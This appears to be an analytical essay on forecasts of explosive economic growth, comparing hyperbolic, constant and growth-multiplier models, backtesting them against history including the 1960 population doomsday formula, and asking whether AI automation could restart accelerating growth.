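Forecasters usually make these choices together. Economists who study frontier economies tend to use income per person, start around 1870 and assume a constant growth rate, so it's hard to tell which choice produces their low probability of explosive growth. Changing one choice at a time shows that the variable and the region affect the probability much less than the starting year, the shape of the trend and the treatment of recent growth.

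### Total output, income per person and the frontier

Measuring income per person does not by itself make an explosion unlikely. Roodman's explosion dates for average world income and for French income are both within 20 years of his date for world output. However, the French date has a standard error of 43 years, and the French data are much weaker evidence against constant growth than the world output data. If the underlying growth rate were constant, evidence against it as strong as the French evidence would still appear about 1.6% of the time, compared with far below 0.1% for the world output evidence.

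The frontier trend looks steady mainly because it begins late. Davidson found that graphs of American income per person show clear acceleration when they begin in 1650 or 1800, but a nearly straight line when they begin in 1870. Total English output accelerates if the graph begins in 1700 and looks roughly exponential if it begins in 1800. He judged these by eye, so the years are approximate. Still, several centuries of frontier data would not by themselves produce a forecast of steady 2% growth.

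### The first year of data

Davidson tested the effect of the starting year directly by refitting Roodman's equation to world output seven times, dropping more of the early data each time. His dates are for the first year of growth above 30%, which comes a few years before the curve reaches infinity.

| First year of data | Median date of explosive growth |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 |
| 2000 BCE | 2046 |
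| 1 CE | 2051 |
| 1000 | 2091 |
| 1300 | 2098 |
| 1600 | 2171 |
| 1800 | 2213 |

The chance of explosive growth by 2100 stays above 50% only if the data start in 1300 or earlier. Removing the first 10,000 years delays the median date by eight years, but removing the next thousand delays it by another 40. World output grew by only about 0.04% a year between the years 1 and 1000, so without that millennium the data show a smaller rise in growth to extend. The slowdown since the mid-20th century also has more influence on a shorter series.

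The cutoff of 1300 is less firm than it looks in the table. The median of 2098 is only two years before 2100, and Davidson warns that the equation fits badly when the data start in 1300 or later, so that small changes to the data or the fitting method could move the date by decades. The last row shows how unreliable these fits are. Its scale effect, B, is 0.03, which is close to exponential growth. At 3% growth, the simple formula for the time left would give about 1,100 years until infinity, so the date of 2213 must depend heavily on the other fitted parameters.

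He also tried ending the series early. With data from 10,000 BCE to 1600 only, B falls to 0.18 and the median moves to 2951. Growth therefore appears to accelerate both before 1600 and after 1800, but neither period alone points to an explosion this century. That forecast depends on the contrast between slow growth before industrialization and fast growth after it. The estimate for the early period is also fragile, because starting in 5000 BCE instead raises B to 0.50.

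When equations of this kind are fitted only to world output since 1950, they typically imply that growth will slow and output will level off. The same equation can therefore predict explosive growth within decades or none at all, depending on the starting year of the data.

### The shapes a model allows

The usual statistical models of growth since 1900 assume that growth cannot keep accelerating. A fairer analysis of the 20th-century data would add a parameter like B and estimate it from the data. Davidson suggests this but has not done it. He suspects that the result would favour slowing growth and leave a small probability of slight acceleration. If he is right, the probability of explosive growth would be low, but higher than the published models imply, because even slight acceleration eventually becomes explosive.

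His guess is plausible, given the results from data since 1950. If it is right, a late starting year makes explosive growth unlikely, and adding the assumption of a constant average makes it virtually impossible.

### Recent growth as noise or as a starting point

Roodman's curve implies growth of about 7% around 2020, when the actual rate was about 3%. If the curve starts from the actual rate, it reaches infinity in about 61 years instead of 26. Growth passes 30% about six years before the curve reaches infinity, so explosive growth begins after about 55 years instead of 20.

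In Roodman's model, past growth affects later growth only through the size of the economy, so the recent shortfall disappears at once and the growth rate jumps from 3% to 7%. That jump covers 1.2 of the about 3.3 doublings needed to go from 3% to 30%, and those doublings would otherwise take the longest.

A forecaster can instead assume the shortfall fades gradually. The table starts from growth at three-sevenths of the curve's rate and uses a B of 0.55 throughout.

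| Treatment of the shortfall | Years until growth passes 30% |
|---|---|
| It disappears at once | 20 |
| Half of the proportional gap closes every 20 years | 34 |
| It never closes | 55 |

Past slowdowns give some guidance on which treatment is best. World output rose only 1.7-fold between 200 BCE and 1000 CE and not at all between 1200 and 1400, yet growth later sped up again. The present pause in acceleration began around 1970 and had lasted only about 50 years by 2020, but output rose 5.4-fold in that time, far more than in either earlier slowdown. At the frontier, the pause has lasted about 120 years and output has risen 10- to 15-fold.

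Calendar time is the natural measure of slowdowns if plagues or bad rulers cause them, because these last about as long in a small economy as in a large one. But the hyperbolic equation ties growth to output. With B at 0.55, a 5.4-fold rise in output should have made growth about 2.5 times faster. Davidson takes the comparison as weak evidence that something systematic, not just bad luck, is holding growth down. That is a reason to give the current growth rate considerable weight, though assuming the shortfall never closes at all is also extreme.

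### The growth multiplier model

Davidson built an alternative, the growth multiplier model, that starts from the world's actual growth rate. It splits history into periods in which output rises by the same factor, such as a doubling, and divides each period's average growth rate by the previous period's to get a growth multiplier. A multiplier of 1.4 means that growth became 40% faster. To forecast, the model draws a past multiplier at random, multiplies the latest growth rate by it, calculates how long the next period will last at the new rate, and repeats.

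The growth rate has risen by about 40% on average with each doubling of output. A simplified version of the model can therefore start at 3% growth in 2019 and multiply the rate by 1.4 after every doubling.

| Doubling | Growth (% a year) | Years taken | Year completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 23.4 | 2042 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 16.8 | 2059 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 2071 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 2080 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 6.4 | 2087 |
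| 6 | 16.1 | 4.6 | 2091 |
| 7 | 22.6 | 3.4 | 2095 |

The next rate is 31.6%, so growth becomes explosive after seven doublings, or about 76 years. The first two doublings take more than half of that time. A smooth curve with the same strength of feedback would reach explosive growth in about 62 years, because the growth rate would rise during each doubling instead of only at the end.

Real multipliers vary much more than this. The table below applies the method to the recent part of Roodman's series.

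| Period in which output doubled | Growth (% a year) | Multiplier from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1771–1871 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 1871–1904 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 1904–1936 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 1936–1962 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 1962–1977 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 1977–2000 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

In his preferred version, Davidson uses periods in which output grows 1.6-fold and makes older multipliers less likely to be selected. The median date of explosive growth is 2093, with a 10% chance by 2036 and a 70% chance by 2200. In about 15% of simulations, explosive growth never occurs. The simplified calculation gives a similar median partly by coincidence. The full model starts from somewhat faster growth, about 3.5%, and applies a multiplier immediately, which makes the date earlier, but its random draws and heavier weighting of recent data make it later.

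The multiplier model reaches a 10% chance of explosive growth at almost the same date as Roodman's equation, which gives 2034. A few large multipliers are enough for a very early explosion. Drawing the 2.5 and 3.0 multipliers in succession, for instance, would raise growth from 3.7% to nearly 28%. Roodman's equation gives a 90% chance by 2065, but the multiplier model never reaches 90%.

The 15% chance of no explosion comes from one feature of the model. Each multiplier it draws is added to the list as another observation, so several slow periods in a row make further slow periods more likely. Davidson defends this by arguing that forecasters who had seen five slow periods would more strongly expect a sixth. When he removes the feature, the chance of no explosion falls to zero and the 70% date moves from 2200 to 2147. The median depends much less on the feature, moving only from 2093 to 2090.

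The starting-year test gives similar results with this model. The median date for explosive growth stays between 2082 and 2093 when the data begin between 10,000 BCE and 1300, then moves to 2117 when they begin in 1600 and 2302 when they begin in 1800. But even with data starting in 1800, there is a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2059. A late starting year lowers the probability, but it stays well above zero as long as the model allows growth to accelerate.

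The model records changes in growth as ratios. Davidson says that recording them in percentage points instead would delay explosive growth considerably. In Roodman's series, growth rises from about 0.05% a year around 4000 BCE to 3.7% in 2000–2019, an average of 0.26 percentage points per doubling of output. If growth started at 3% and rose by 0.26 points with each doubling, it would take more than 600 years to reach 30%. Growth still accelerates under this rule, but output never becomes infinite. The demographer Ronald Lee used a similar form in a 1988 model of population and technology.

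The full historical record fits a growth rate that rises by equal ratios better than one that rises by equal amounts. If growth had risen by equal amounts from the start of the record, it would have been about 1.9% a year between 1520 and 1771, when it was about 0.3%. But since 1871 growth has risen so little that either rule fits about equally well. Much of the case for a rapid explosion therefore depends on older data, even in a model that starts from today's growth rate.

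### Discounting old data

Forecasters can give the ancient data less weight instead of deleting them. The multiplier model can reduce an observation's weight each time output halves going back in time. With a discount factor of 0.9, an observation from when output was half its present size gets 90% of full weight, and one from when output was a quarter of its present size gets 81%. The weights in the table are relative to an observation from 2000.

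| Discount factor | Weight of 1820 | Weight of 3000 BCE | Median date, 1.6-fold periods | Median date, doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 100% | 100% | 2084 | 2071 |
| 0.95 | 74% | 49% | 2088 | 2072 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 23% | 2093 | 2075 |
| 0.85 | 38% | 10% | 2105 | 2081 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 4% | 2130 | 2090 |

Davidson prefers a discount factor of 0.9 and considers 0.8 or lower unreasonable for a forecast this long, because the last 50 years would then dominate. Within the range he accepts, discounting delays the median by about 20 years at most. With a factor of 0.7, the median is 2274 if each period covers 1.6-fold growth, but 2105 if each covers a doubling. The 1.6-fold periods are short enough to capture the slower growth of the 2010s, and a steep discount magnifies its effect. They may also capture ordinary booms and recessions, which are weak evidence about growth over a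 century.

Discounting older data more steeply pushes the forecast date of explosive growth later because the large growth multipliers are old. The five multipliers since 1871 average about 1.12. If growth started at 3% in 2019 and rose by 12% with each doubling of output, it would not pass 30% until about 2220. The right discount depends on whether the economy still works as it did when growth was accelerating, which cannot be determined from growth figures alone. Davidson acknowledges that even his preferred discount may give early data too much weight if extra output no longer leads to a larger workforce.

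### What counts as explosive growth

Published probabilities also refer to different events. Roodman's 2047 is the median date of infinite output, and his 10⁻⁶⁹ is the chance that output never becomes infinite, even after 2100. Davidson's 2043 comes from the same equation but refers to the first year of growth above 30%. In the multiplier model, growth has to stay above 30% for a whole period, which is the time output takes to grow 1.6-fold and lasts less than two years at that rate.

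Davidson's own overall estimate of about 30% uses a stricter definition, under which world output per person must grow by over 30% a year for more than ten years, beginning before 2100. Ten years of 30% growth would make the average person almost 14 times richer. An economy that grew by 35% a year for three years and then ran short of energy would meet the one-year definition of explosive growth but not the ten-year one. The fitted hyperbola cannot strictly meet the ten-year definition because it reaches infinity about six years after growth passes 30%.

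It makes little difference whether the threshold applies to total output or output per person, because population growth is below 1% a year. The length of the period over which growth is averaged matters far more. The expert survey uses a 90-year average, which even a decade of explosive growth would raise to only about 4.8%.

The table lists the forecasts for 2100 and the event each one describes. Every probability is conditional on the chosen record and model being right, so none accounts for the possibility that the trend is the wrong one. Where only a median is available, the table shows whether the probability is above or below 50%.

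| Trend and treatment | Event by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE, hyperbolic, recent shortfall as noise | A year of growth above 30% | Over 90% |
| The same, with data from 1300 | A year of growth above 30% | Just over 50% |
| The same, with data from 1600 or 1800 | A year of growth above 30% | Under 50% |
| World output since 10,000 BCE, growth multipliers applied to the recent rate | A period of growth above 30% | Just over 50% |
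| The same, with data from 1800 | A period of growth above 30% | Between 10% and 50% |
| Two past jumps, counted by doublings of output | Another jump | About 22% (range 3% to 59%) |
| Expert survey, with a fitted bell curve | Average income growth of at least 4.8% from 2010 to 2100 | Just under 1% |
| Expert survey, with a fitted bell curve | Average income growth above 30% from 2010 to 2100 | About 10⁻¹³⁷ |
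| Frontier income per person since 1870, constant rate | A year of growth above 30% | Zero, by assumption |

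## How each trend would have forecast the past

These probabilities are reliable only if the trends behind them are. One way to check a trend is to apply its forecasting rule only to data from before some past date and compare the forecast with what happened next.

### Constant growth and the observed range

Forecasts that assume constant growth are far too low when they start before industrialisation. World output grew by about 0.3% a year between 1520 and 1771. At that rate, output would have roughly doubled between 1771 and 2019. It actually doubled seven times, a 128-fold increase, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Starting from 1400, growth of 0.3% a year gives a sixfold rise by 2019, but output rose more than 250-fold between 1500 and 2019.

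A related rule is that growth will stay within the range already observed. Davidson lists this among the objections to explosive growth, since 30% a year is far above any rate recorded for the world economy. But he notes that in Roodman's series growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. The data behind the ancient dates are poor, but the rise since the 18th century is not in doubt. In 1750, 3% growth was about as far above the usual rate as 30% is now, so a forecaster using this rule would have ruled it out.

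The objection is more convincing when it concerns the speed of change. Since 1771, the growth rate has at most about tripled from one doubling of output to the next. Going from the 3.7% of 2000–2019 to 30% would be an eightfold rise, which would be unprecedented in that record if it happened within one doubling. But two threefold rises would be enough, and growth rose almost that much over the two doublings from 1771 to 1904. So the objection counts more against explosive growth in the 2030s than in the 2090s.

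Constant growth has a much better record at the frontier. American income per person grew by 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929. Extending that rate for 78 years, to 2007, gives a 3.9-fold rise. Income actually rose 5.6-fold, so the forecast would have been about 30% too low. World output since 1900 has also been fairly predictable. Using each 30-year period's growth rate to forecast the next period gives errors of 21% to 25% in the final level of output.

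But the frontier result depends on starting in 1870. Someone in that year who extended the 0.95% annual growth of 1790 to 1840 would have expected income to rise 3.7-fold by 2007, but it rose nearly 16-fold. Philippon's forecasts of American productivity from 1983 to 2019 were too high when they assumed constant percentage growth.

### Constant and accelerating growth compared

The table applies two simple rules to world output. Under the first, the forecast for each doubling is the growth rate during the previous doubling. Under the second, the forecast is 46% higher than that rate, as a scale effect of 0.55 implies. All figures are percentages a year.

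| Doubling of output | Constant rule | Accelerating rule | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1771–1871 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1871–1904 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 1904–1936 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 1936–1962 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 1962–1977 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 1977–2000 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 2000–2019 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

The constant rule's forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.6 and the accelerating rule's by a factor of 1.5. If the test starts in 1904, the constant rule does slightly better, with a typical error of a factor of 1.3 against 1.4. The accelerating rule also has an unfair advantage, because its 46% was fitted to the whole series, including these seven doublings.

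Roodman tested his full model by fitting it, for each observation, only to earlier data. He then ran 10,000 simulated futures from each fit, allowing for uncertainty in the fitted parameters, and checked where actual output fell among them. If the model is right, the observations should be spread evenly across the simulated range, with about half above the median. The earliest fits often failed because there were so few data points, and the procedure became stable only around 1500.

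As in the fit to the full series, output was above the curve during the first century of the industrial revolution and has been below it since 1960. A forecaster using this curve in the early 19th century would have correctly expected growth to speed up, but by too little. If the model were right and its errors were independent, six observations in a row would all fall below the median, as those from 1970 to 2019 did, about once in 64 tries. This run is a warning sign, though anyone who searches a long record for unusual runs will eventually find some.

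The forecast explosion date has also moved later. Roodman's median date was 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019, so the explosion came only three years closer in 19 years. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, but it would have risen about fivefold on a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2031 with the scale effect he estimated from the data up to 2000.

A forecast of accelerating growth would have done no better for income per person in France. Roodman's estimate of the scale effect there is 0.945, which means growth should almost double each time income per person doubles. French income per person nearly doubled between 1870 and 1913, but growth then fell. The two world wars are an obvious possible explanation. Growth boomed after 1950, but the boom owed much to reconstruction and catch-up.

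### The population forecast for November 2026

One weakness of backward tests is that the person running them already knows what happened. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, however, published their forecast in 1960, and its date has now passed. Their formula puts world population at about 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
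|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2017 | 19 | 7.6 |
| February 2026 | 240 | 8.3 |

The last population figure comes from United Nations data that the magazine Selecciones (2026) reported. Population grew about 0.9% in 2025, judging by the IMF's figures for total output and output per person, while the formula implied growth of 53% a year at the start of that year.

The forecast did well for about three decades. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that it would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable, according to a Science article quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). But Stuart Umpleby's 1987 piece in Science was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population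 was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the forecast date.

The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says that the forecast's accuracy began to falter around 1993, while *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, puts the break around 2000. Population growth had peaked in 1968, about 25 years before the total fell below the curve. A total can therefore stay close to an accelerating curve for decades after the acceleration has stopped, so a good fit to the level of world output is weak evidence that growth is still speeding up.

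Von Foerster and colleagues had offered their own backward test, claiming that rulers from Charlemagne to Napoleon could have predicted when population would explode with ever smaller errors. However, they measured these errors against their own estimate of 2026. The shrinking errors show that the estimate became more stable as data accumulated, but population did not explode on the estimated date. World output gives a much less stable date, since Davidson's fit to data ending in 1600 put explosive growth in 2951.

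Von Foerster and his co-authors probably did not believe their forecast. Their subtitle made it conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that they expected some form of population control. The 1960 paper says that stabilising the population would mean halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, and mentions legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as possible means. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Joel Cohen, a population biologist, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

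Javier Birchenall, an economist also quoted by Slashdot, sees the 1960 formula's failure as a warning against extrapolating from exceptional periods of history. But the formula was fitted to estimates covering about 2,000 years, so using a longer record would not have helped much. It failed because growth stopped responding to population size as it had before, and the old data could not show that this was about to happen.

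The failed population forecast matters for world output because the two forecasts use the same equation and much of the same evidence. Before 1500, nearly all the growth in Roodman's output series is population growth. The failure does not refute the output curve, since output can rise without more people, but it shows that a curve that closely fits two millennia of data can stop fitting within a generation.

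Supporters of a hyperbolic trend can also keep the curve after the date it predicts turns out to be wrong. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that moving the date to around 2100 and adjusting one other parameter still gives a reasonably good fit to population. Because supporters can make this kind of adjustment repeatedly, a forecast tests the trend only if they say beforehand how slow growth would have to be, and for how long, before they gave up the curve.

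### Earlier slowdowns and the present one

Supporters of the accelerating curve can answer that growth has stalled before and later sped up. The table gives Davidson's figures for these slowdowns and adds how much faster growth should have become, given the rise in output and a scale effect of 0.55.

| Slowdown | Length (years) | Rise in output | Expected increase in the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
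| World, 200 BCE–1000 CE | 1,200 | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| World, 1200–1400 | 200 | None | None |
| World, 1970–2020 | 50 | 5.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Frontier, since about 1900 | 120 | 10- to 15-fold | 3.5- to 4.4-fold |

The curve implied that the growth rate would rise by about a third between 200 BCE and 1000 CE. Ancient data are too poor to show whether such a small change happened. The curve also implied a 2.5-fold increase in the recent period, and the data for that period are good enough to rule it out. The frontier comparison is rougher, because it applies a scale effect estimated for world output to a few rich economies, but growth there fell even further short of the implied acceleration.

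The ancient slowdowns are therefore poor precedents for the present one. Both ended, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the present one will end too. Growth today is many times faster than in the year 1000, so any slowdown before then must have ended.

### What so few tests can establish

The accelerating rule came closer to actual growth in five of the seven doublings, though two of those five were nearly ties. If the rules were equally good and the doublings independent, the accelerating rule would still come closer at least five times out of seven about 23% of the time. The doublings are not independent, however. For example, the boom of 1962 to 1977 raised both rules' forecasts for the next doubling and made both too high.

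The failure of the 1960 forecast, the low output observations since 1960 and the receding explosion date all partly reflect the slowdown in population growth, so they are not fully independent evidence. Suppose each result is twice as likely if the acceleration has ended as if it continues. Three independent results would turn even odds that it has ended into odds of 8 to 1. If all three came entirely from one event, the odds would be only 2 to 1. The correct odds are somewhere in between, and nobody has a good way to calculate them.

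The tests are more useful against extreme confidence. A forecaster in 1750 who thought a tenfold rise in the growth rate was impossible would have been wrong, and steady growth since 1900 is too short a record to justify the same certainty now. The accelerating curve has overestimated growth for half a century, so Roodman's 10⁻⁶⁹ probability that no explosion ever comes is also unreasonable as a degree of belief. Two tenfold rises in 12,000 years are too few for us to distinguish a 5% chance of another by 2100 from a 50% chance.

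## Whether AI would bring back the older trend

Growth figures alone cannot show whether the acceleration before 1900 ended for good or only paused. An explanation of why it stopped might. The most developed explanation concerns population, and it leads to an argument that AI could make the 12,000-year record relevant again:

1. For most of history, growth accelerated because more output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas.
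2. The demographic transition, the shift to smaller families, broke this loop from about 1880.
3. An economy could build more AI workers whenever it produced more, provided that AI could do human work.
4. More output would then mean more labor and more ideas, as it once did, and growth would accelerate again.

Davidson bases this argument on accumulable inputs, whose quantity rises when output rises. Machines have always been accumulable, but labor was accumulable only while extra output led to larger families. The timing fits reasonably well. Growth at the frontier levelled off within a few decades of 1880, and growth in world output and growth in population both peaked around 1970.

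In some models the old loop and the new one are mathematically the same. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes an economy in which machines do all the work and natural resources are fixed. Replacing the machines with people in the equations gives Kremer's model of the distant past.

### Did people and ideas cause the acceleration?

Countries share ideas, so comparing large countries with small ones is not a fair test of theories in which more people mean faster growth. Large countries do not generally grow faster, but as Charles Jones pointed out in 1997, Belgium's growth does not come mainly from ideas that Belgians invented. A fair test needs economies that cannot learn from each other, and Kremer's five isolated regions come closest to that.

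The industrial revolution is a more serious difficulty. Davidson acknowledges that most research on very long-run growth attributes the acceleration to a structural transition around that time, not to a feedback loop that had been running for millennia. Coal, for instance, made English production less dependent on land. If cheap energy caused the acceleration, a larger workforce alone would not have the same effect.

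The economic historian Joel Mokyr offers another explanation. He argues that modern growth began when knowledge of how nature works and knowledge of how to make things started to improve each other. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) tests this by measuring how innovative individual published titles were and how much they drew on the other kind of knowledge. Before the 18th century, titles that drew more on the other kind were less innovative or no different. By the middle of the 18th century, they were more innovative. This suggests that feedback between the two kinds of knowledge did drive growth, but that it was only about a century old when the demographic transition began. If so, a curve fitted to data since 10,000 BCE would mix two different processes.

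In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) treat culture and institutions as corrections to the population-based explanation of growth. They argue that institutions influenced which country industrialised first and will influence which one first experiences explosive growth. This is a fair account of where growth took off, but it doesn't explain why the whole world's growth rate rose so much faster after 1800 than Roodman's curve implied.

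AI could cause explosive growth even if population didn't cause the old acceleration. If each machine could build one copy of itself a year without human help, the number of machines would double every year, even without new ideas. If machines also got better at building machines, growth would accelerate. Trammell and Korinek get this result from a standard model of production, without assuming anything about the Middle Ages. So if the population explanation is wrong, forecasters lose their reason to extend the 12,000-year curve, but they still have a separate reason to expect much faster growth from AI.

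### Did ideas become harder to find?

Growth may have stopped accelerating because research became harder, not because families became smaller. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, quoted in Samuel Hammond's critique for the Foundation for American Innovation, estimate that American research productivity halves every 13 years. At that rate, research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant. If rising difficulty ended the acceleration, adding AI workers might not restart it.

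Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if two numbers add up to more than 1. The first is the share of output that goes to accumulable inputs, which measures how strongly output responds when those inputs increase. The second is the return to research. They take a value of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, which means that technology eventually grows by 0.32% for every 1% growth in research effort. Growth accelerates when the sum exceeds 1 because doubling the inputs and the research then eventually more than doubles output.

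The table applies this rule to three economies. It uses Kremer's figure of one-third for land's share of output in a farming economy, a share of one-third for capital today, and a natural resource share of 5%, the upper limit that Trammell and Korinek give.

| Economy | Share of accumulable inputs | Return to research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, with population rising with output | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
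| Modern, with constant population | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| AI replaces all human labor | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.27 |

In the modern economy, the sum is far below 1 even on the generous assumption that money can replace researchers. The return to research would have to be about twice as high for growth to accelerate. If population still rose with output, the sum would be 1.27, the same as with AI. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion from several growth models. If population had kept rising with output, growth would have kept accelerating through the 20th century even though ideas were getting harder to find. The demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even if research had been considerably easier.

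The farming economy fits the argument less well. At today's return to research, its sum is just under 1, so the loop of people and ideas would not quite have made growth accelerate. Kremer avoided this problem by assuming that inventions never get harder to make. If he was right about the past, research has become harder since then, and smaller families are only part of the reason growth stopped accelerating. Davidson allows for this possibility too.

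Hammond doubts that the return to research would stay at 0.32 as AI workers multiplied, and expects it to fall toward zero without a major breakthrough. But if AI replaces all labor, any return above 0.05 is enough for growth to accelerate. Diminishing returns to research are therefore a weak objection to predictions of accelerating growth after full automation, though a much stronger one if automation is only partial.

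Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate what would happen with no new ideas at all. In their model, growth passes 30% a year if the cost of an AI that does one person's work is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, from the price of computing in 2023 and an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Saving 20% of output would then be enough, or about 40% if the equipment wears out quickly. However, if the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is also a serious estimate, the economy would have to save everything it produced. The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it falls tenfold in a little over eight years. So this uncertainty affects when AI workers become cheap enough more than whether they do, as long as computing keeps getting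 cheaper and someone writes software as efficient as the brain.

### How much of the work must AI do?

In standard models, automating research alone would not restore the old trend. Trammell and Korinek estimate that it would raise long-run growth in technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half. With population growing by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. People would still have to produce the goods, so their number would limit how fast the economy could build more computers for research.

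A boom could still come before that limit applied. According to Trammell and Korinek, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of these chips has been doubling every ten months, while Bloom's estimate implies that research effort has to double only every 13 years to keep growth constant. A research boom might also produce robots that finish automating everything else.

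Software may be an exception to the usual pattern of diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If AI did that research, each improvement would add more than enough research capacity to produce the next one. AI could then improve very quickly without more chips, though this alone would not make the rest of the economy grow.

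*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how automating AI research could affect the wider economy. In the model, progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, output goes to infinity within six years if software research is fully automated and just 5% of research in other sectors is automated. On this model, the argument for a return to the older trend requires much less automation. But the six years begin only once software research is fully automated, and the model is too new to have been tested against events.

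Tasks that AI cannot do could hold back growth. People may keep doing some tasks because customers prefer it, as in Davidson's example of carers. Trammell and Korinek add sports, religious services and the oversight of AI.

How much such tasks matter depends on how easily other goods can replace them. Economists often model output as

output = (average of x^ρ across tasks)^(1/ρ)

where x is the amount of each task the economy performs, and a more negative ρ means worse bottlenecks. Let f be the share of tasks that AI can't do, and suppose that AI does unlimited amounts of the rest. Because ρ is negative, the unlimited tasks drop out of the average and output becomes f^(1/ρ) times its former level. If displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/f times as much labor, and output rises by that factor again. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

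| Bottlenecks | Half of tasks automated, workers stay | Half automated, workers move | 90% automated, workers stay | 90% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (ρ = −0.5) | 4 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Severe (ρ = −2) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 32 |

These assumptions explain why two economists disagree about the effect of infinite productivity in half of all tasks. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, calculated that it would raise income by only 50%. Davidson replied that it would quadruple output. Jones's figure corresponds to fairly severe bottlenecks and Davidson's to moderate ones, and neither calculation lets workers move between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.14, but these describe how easily capital replaces labor in the present economy, which may be a poor guide to an economy run mostly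 by AI.

Ten years of 30% growth would raise output 14-fold. With severe bottlenecks, automating 90% of tasks within a decade would produce that rise only if displaced workers could do the remaining jobs. The calculation also assumes unlimited AI labor. If AI could supply only nine times as much work as people do now, even full automation could raise output at most about tenfold.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report results from GATE, a simulation by the research organisation Epoch AI that includes bottlenecks of this kind. In the simulation, world growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do roughly 50% to 70%. After they added slower investment and workers who can't change tasks, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks. But the same model gave growth of 23% for 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.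 It also put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, when the largest announced project was $500 billion. The results are decent evidence that bottlenecks need not stop an acceleration. Because the model is so far from actual behaviour, they are very weak evidence of how much automation it would take to start one.

### What AI can do in late 2026

AI in late 2026 can replace human labor only in part. It often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, though people still direct much of that work. Trammell and Korinek report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, projected in 2025 that AI could fully automate coding by 2026. AI has since automated much of the writing of code, but not the whole job of a programmer. Davidson and colleagues note that AI companies also increasingly use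 AI in their own research. The loop they describe has therefore started but is incomplete.

AI is further behind in physical work, and Trammell and Korinek describe progress in robotics as slower. This matters because an economy without robots still needs people to build its chips and power plants. AI also needs perhaps 10,000 times more data than a person to learn the same skill. The data needed for a given ability has been halving about every year, and closing the gap at that pace would take around 13 years. Until then, AI may struggle with work that leaves few written records.

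National statistics show little sign of approaching explosive growth. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests for it, such as whether capital's share of income is rising quickly. In American data to 2014, five tests showed no movement toward explosive growth, and the other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would not arrive until around 2100. Trammell and Korinek say that extending the analysis to 2025 gives the same conclusions. World growth of about 3% in 2026 is also ordinary. These results are a good reason to doubt that AI has already replaced much labor, but they are weaker evidence about the 2030s, because economic data could give very little warning of an explosion that began in AI research.

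### Limits that automation would not remove

A fully automated economy would still depend on materials, experiments, governments and customers. Hammond quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says there are not enough resources of the kinds now in use to produce 30 times as much output. At 3.5% growth, the economy would reach that size in a century. At 30% growth, it would take 13 years, and new materials and energy sources would have to become available in that time.

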